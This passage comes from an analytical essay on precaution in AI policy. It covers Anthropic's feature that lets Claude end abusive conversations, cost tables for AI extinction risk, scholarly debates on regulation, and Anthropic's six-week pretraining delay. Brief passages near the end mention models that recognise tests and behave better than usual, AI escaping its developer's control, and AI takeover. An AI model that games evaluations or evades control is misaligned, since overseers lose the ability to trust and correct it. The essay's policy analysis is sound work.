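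Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbors to protect researchers from certain lawsuits. Nair and colleagues had also seen lawsuits as an obstacle to precaution.

### Letting a model leave an abusive conversation

Anthropic has taken precautions against harming its AI models, although such harm may be impossible. In August 2025, it let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end some conversations in its consumer chat service. It called this one of the "low-cost interventions" it was developing in case its models have welfare, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes the feature in enough detail to apply the six steps to it.

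An AI model might suffer when people abuse it. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress" when users kept asking for harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. A model might behave this way without feeling anything, and Anthropic said it remained highly uncertain about Claude's moral status.

The number of abusive conversations can stand in for exposure. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) offers a formula for the wider risk:

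net suffering risk = *p(C)* × *n* × *d*

Here *p(C)* is the probability that a type of AI is conscious, *n* is the number of such AIs, and *d* is how much they might suffer. Even if consciousness is unlikely, the risk can be large when there are billions of AIs. But it is unclear what counts as one AI. If one model holds a million conversations at once, *n* could be one or a million.

Anthropic could also reduce exposure by suspending the accounts of abusive users or withdrawing the model from public use. Withdrawal would prevent every abusive conversation, but everyone else would lose the model too.

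Ending conversations affects far fewer people. Claude may do it only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. The user can't send more messages in that conversation, but can immediately start another or edit earlier messages to take the old one in a new direction. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature. A forum post, *Anthropic Lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 End Conversations*, called the change perhaps the first chance to see how the public reacts to an AI welfare measure that inconveniences people even slightly.

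Anthropic gave no dollar figure for the feature's cost, so this example uses an invented one. If the feature cost $500,000 and ended 500,000 abusive conversations over its lifetime, it would cost $1 per conversation. If there were a 1% chance that the model could suffer, the feature would be worth its cost only if it were worth at least $100 to prevent the suffering from one such conversation in a model known to suffer. No one knows whether it is, and society has no figure for preventing distress in an AI model comparable to what it pays to prevent a human death. A developer would probably have to limit its spending to a share of its budget instead.

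The feature is easier to justify because it may have other uses. Anthropic said the feature was also relevant to alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, and to its safeguards against misuse. In its announcement, the company called the feature an ongoing experiment and asked for feedback, but it named no date or finding that would lead it to expand or end the feature.

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) suggests researching whether an AI has "valenced" states, ones that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Scientists may be able to find this out even if they never agree on whether the AI is conscious. Similarly, sharks lack the cells needed to tell colors apart, so we know they do not experience color even without knowing whether they are conscious. McClelland assumes that a being matters morally only if it is sentient, which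 requires experiences that feel good or bad. If researchers showed that a model had no valenced states, its developer could therefore stop spending money on protecting it from suffering.

### The harm that welfare precautions can do

Precautions for AI welfare can harm others. McClelland points out that money spent on machines that feel nothing could have helped people or animals that certainly can suffer. Restricting AI development could also deprive people of its benefits. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that reducing risks to human society should come first while it remains uncertain whether AI is conscious.

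Anthropic gives priority to people where the conflict is most serious, by directing Claude not to use the feature if a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The objection would be much stronger against more demanding measures. For example, a developer that stopped testing how its models respond to abuse, in order to spare the models, could miss dangers to the public.

A low-cost precaution may also do too little, since, as McClelland notes, a sentient AI could deserve much more. Advocates of precaution limit costs partly by requiring a minimum probability of sentience before acting. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes acting when the chance would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland replies that estimates of AI sentience are too uncertain to show whether a model meets such a threshold. This is a serious problem for expensive measures, but it matters less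 for a feature that costs almost nothing, because such a feature would be reasonable at a wide range of probabilities.

### Not building AI that might be conscious

Some philosophers would avoid the dilemma. Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on developing AI that could be conscious, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue against creating AI whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland calls this the "Avoidance Strategy". Despite the name, it is closer to the strong precautionary principle than to prudent avoidance, because it stops an activity until the doubt is gone, however large the sacrifice.

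Not building AI whose consciousness is uncertain has an advantage over protecting it afterward, because no model suffers and no one spends money on the welfare of machines that may feel nothing. But experts disagree about which systems are uncertain cases. Some confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models and others do not, so a ban might cover every chatbot or none. McClelland thinks a revised strategy, based on valenced states (experiences that feel good or bad), is more promising.

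Prudent avoidance would allow refusing to build AI models in some narrow cases. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* raises the possibility that researchers will create millions of AI models to simulate depression and study its effects. If they could learn as much from a few thousand, making fewer would cost little and greatly reduce the number of models that might suffer. Giving up all general-purpose language models would cost their users far more, exceeding any modest spending limit.

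## When low-cost precautions are not enough for AI

Prudent avoidance keeps total spending low partly because a power line exposes only the people near it. In the earlier example of a planned line, a limit of $3,000 a person would allow up to $450,000 to keep 150 people out of the field. Some experts fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. Applied to 8 billion people, the same limit would allow $24 trillion, far more than a modest cost.

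The $3,000 figure reflected a judgment about power lines, so the limit for AI needs its own calculation.

### What a small chance of extinction is worth preventing

If there is a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. At an assumed round figure of $10 million per death avoided, removing the whole risk is worth $80 billion, and a measure that removes a tenth of it is worth up to $8 billion. That is only $1 for each person alive, so a precaution can be very cheap per person and still cost more than most government programs.

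The answer depends almost entirely on the probability:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Most worth paying to remove a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $8 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $800 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | $800 trillion |

The last figure is several times the world's annual output, so it is useless as a budget. No one can measure which row is right, because AI has never caused an extinction and there are no past frequencies to use.

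Experts can disagree widely even about a machine they know well. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated it at about 1 in 100. A disagreement that large about AI could change the answer from $8 billion to $8 trillion.

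### The case for stronger action

Price, a philosopher who used to direct research on existential risk at Cambridge, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one would be much worse than an unnecessary exam. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction from AI need a far stronger case than people who want to take it seriously.

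Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk. But it is unclear what would correspond to a flight in AI. One model, one year of development and the whole future of the technology would each give a different standard. Price's argument also concerns which risks deserve attention and offers little guidance on what to do about them, so a regulator could accept all of it and still adopt only low-cost measures.

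In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Tokson responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restrictions. Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, when a technology's effects are uncertain and there is a nontrivial chance of catastrophe. On this basis, Tokson supported California's SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction.

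Taken literally, though, maximin does not favor that bill, because the worst outcome with or without it is that AI kills everyone. Only a policy that ruled out this outcome would rank higher, and even a ban might not rule it out, since someone could violate the ban. Tokson uses a looser version, in which regulation only has to reduce a meaningful risk of catastrophe. That is more sensible, but it requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, and maximin was supposed to make that unnecessary.

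Tokson thinks people can roughly estimate the risk of extinction from AI by multiplying three probabilities: that researchers build AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then wipes us out. Past events offer some guidance on each. AI already beats people at chess, one system meant to sort data quickly instead deleted it, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. But differences between people's estimates multiply too. Probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25% give a 10% chance of extinction, while 50%, 5% and 4% give 0.1%.

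*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, because international law protects the right to life and waiting for certainty could make the harm irreversible. Even if courts accepted this argument, they would still have to decide how much regulation the duty requires.

### Pascal's mugging and lost benefits

Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *Rules for Robots* against "Pascal's mugging", the argument that any cost is worth bearing if it reduces even the remotest chance of human extinction. He fears that governments could bankrupt themselves "chasing phantom risks". He would ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work.

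The warning applies best to the top of the table, but the sums there are fairly small. A one-in-a-billion risk justifies spending only $8 million on a measure that removes a tenth of it. The mugging becomes more dangerous when people also increase the harm they count. For example, including a trillion future people who would never be born multiplies every figure in the table by 125. A 10% chance of extinction is not a mugging, since few people would call it remote.

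Demanding evidence is also harder to justify for extinction than for other risks, because the only conclusive proof would come too late. Broughel partly agrees. He thinks strict rules can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He and Tokson therefore disagree more about how likely the worst outcomes are than about the principle.

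Broughel also objects that precautions can harm people. European rules on genetically modified crops delayed golden rice, which supplies the vitamin A that many poor people's diets lack, by as much as ten years according to some estimates. Delaying AI could do similar harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an incentive to be optimistic about its products, but lost cures should still count against a delay. A delay that caused 8,000 deaths would cancel the benefit of removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, at least if only people alive today count.

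A pause could also increase the danger by holding back careful companies while rogue states or criminals catch up. Broughel prefers "resilience", which relies on markets and growing wealth to help society cope with whatever happens. In his table of eight scenarios, resilience is clearly better in four and prevention is never clearly better. But this count gives each scenario equal weight, however likely it is. The four include one in which human-level AI is impossible and one in which it is harmless, and resilience is easily the better choice in both.

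### When to wait and monitor

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, offers a middle position. The model comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal from noise. A regulator can make two mistakes: blocking AI that would have been harmless, or allowing AI that turns out to be harmful. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is harmful, *B* the cost of wrongly blocking it, and *A* the cost of wrongly allowing it. The decision depends on the ratio of the two expected costs:

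*R* = (1 − *p*) × *B* / (*p* × *A*)

If *R* is very small, the regulator should block the AI without waiting, and if *R* is very large, the regulator should allow it. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor, because the expected losses from the two possible mistakes are close enough that ordinary evidence could change the decision. When one expected loss is far larger than the other, only extraordinary evidence could do so, and there is little point in waiting for it.

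The size of the middle range depends on how well scientists can tell harmful AI from harmless AI. If they cannot tell them apart at all, the middle range disappears, and the regulator should block when *R* is below 1 and allow when *R* is above 1. Kaivanto points out that people who do not trust the science are in the same position. Each group then acts on its own view of the costs, and society polarizes.

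Using the model still requires estimating a probability, *p*. Suppose that blocking harmless AI would forgo $1 trillion in benefits, and that harmful AI would kill 8 billion people, whose lives are valued at $10 million each. *R* is then about 125 if *p* is 1 in 10 million, but about 0.01 if *p* is 1 in 1,000. The first result weighs against blocking AI and the second weighs in favor of it, and serious people hold both views.

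A regulator can, however, make waiting reasonable by limiting the harm a mistake could do. In a "regulatory sandbox", a company tries out its AI for a limited time, on a limited scale and under close supervision. This suits a medical chatbot in ten clinics better than a general-purpose model that thieves might copy or that might escape its developer's control, because the model's damage might spread beyond the trial.

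### Do weak rules lead to stronger ones?

People who want an international ban on superintelligent AI might still support low-cost rules as a first step. Safety reports and whistleblower protections could reveal frightening behavior by a model, which could persuade governments to do more. A government that wants to restrict training must also know who can do it, so reporting rules could help prepare for a ban.

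But low-cost rules could also take the place of stronger ones. Legislators may think they have dealt with the problem, and campaigners who spend a year on a weak bill lose time they could have spent on a stronger one. A company that must publish and follow a safety policy may commit to very little in it.

The evidence does not settle whether weak regulations lead to strong ones. Psychologists have tested whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one, known as the foot-in-the-door effect. In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, Beaman, Cole and colleagues (1983) combined these studies and found mixed results, including some in which the small request made people less likely to agree to the large one. How individuals respond to requests is also a poor guide to how legislatures act. Only some weak regulations came before strong ones, and in those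 cases a change in public opinion may have caused both.

California's power-line policy did not become stricter over time. Its 4% benchmark was the same in 2006 as in 1993, but that may only show that the evidence of harm had not become much stronger. With AI, California tried a stronger measure first, SB 1047. After the governor vetoed it, the state passed a lighter law that requires developers to publish their safety policies. A weak bill is most likely to displace a strong one when the two compete for the same votes or campaigners. Supporting a weak bill has little downside when no stronger one has a chance of passing.

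### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

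Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay announcing the delay, he also described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to slow down enough to develop AI safely, while keeping authoritarian states from developing it first.

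The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much Anthropic's delay of a training run would postpone dangerous AI. Its model gave a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Anthropic continued its other research, so its staff could keep making progress while the training run was on hold. On this estimate, delaying pretraining by two or three weeks postpones dangerous AI by about one day.

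These figures measure different things. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could prevent a theft even though dangerous abilities arrive almost on schedule. But it gives society very little extra time to prepare. Outsiders would need to know what Anthropic fixed in those weeks, and whether it could have done so without postponing the run, to judge the delay as a security precaution.

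After StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether it was "safety-washing". The reader suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. A third pointed to more demanding steps, including moving researchers from improving models' abilities to safety work.

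Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve future models. The AI Futures Project expects this to do more than the six-week delay if the company keeps it up, because the wait applies to every new model. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by about two months.

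Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even the longer wait would gain much less time than that. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay would be this short because companies would carry on their research with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

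Critics disagree with Amodei about how much caution is enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that competent management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, the group wants the United States to pause soon and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

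### Four tests for a decision-maker

A decision-maker can ask four questions before relying on cheap precautions alone.

A break-in at one hospital can do only limited damage, so officials can work out how much to spend on security tests much as the Carnegie Mellon researchers did for rerouting a power line. If a harm could reach everyone, a spending limit per person no longer keeps total spending modest. Officials then have to state what probability they are assuming and check whether they would make the same decision if it were ten or a hundred times lower.

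A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that someone has stolen or that it has published. This is a reason to spend more on security before training a dangerous model, and it makes the stated purpose of Anthropic's delay sensible even if six weeks proves too short. Reversibility also matters when choosing a precaution, since a company can easily end a 14-day wait, while a new licensing agency may be hard to abolish.

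**Will evidence arrive in time?** Broughel expects early signs of trouble before an AI catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, a government that waits for clear proof could still be drafting its rules when the danger arrives. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is if the model recognizes them and behaves better than usual. Waiting is safer when officials have agreed in advance on what would trigger action and can then act quickly.

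**Can rivals undo the precaution?** Rivals can cancel much of the benefit of one company's delay by pressing ahead, although they cannot undo a hospital's repairs to its own computers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools for a joint slowdown. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could show that they had slowed. Discussing earlier, temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.
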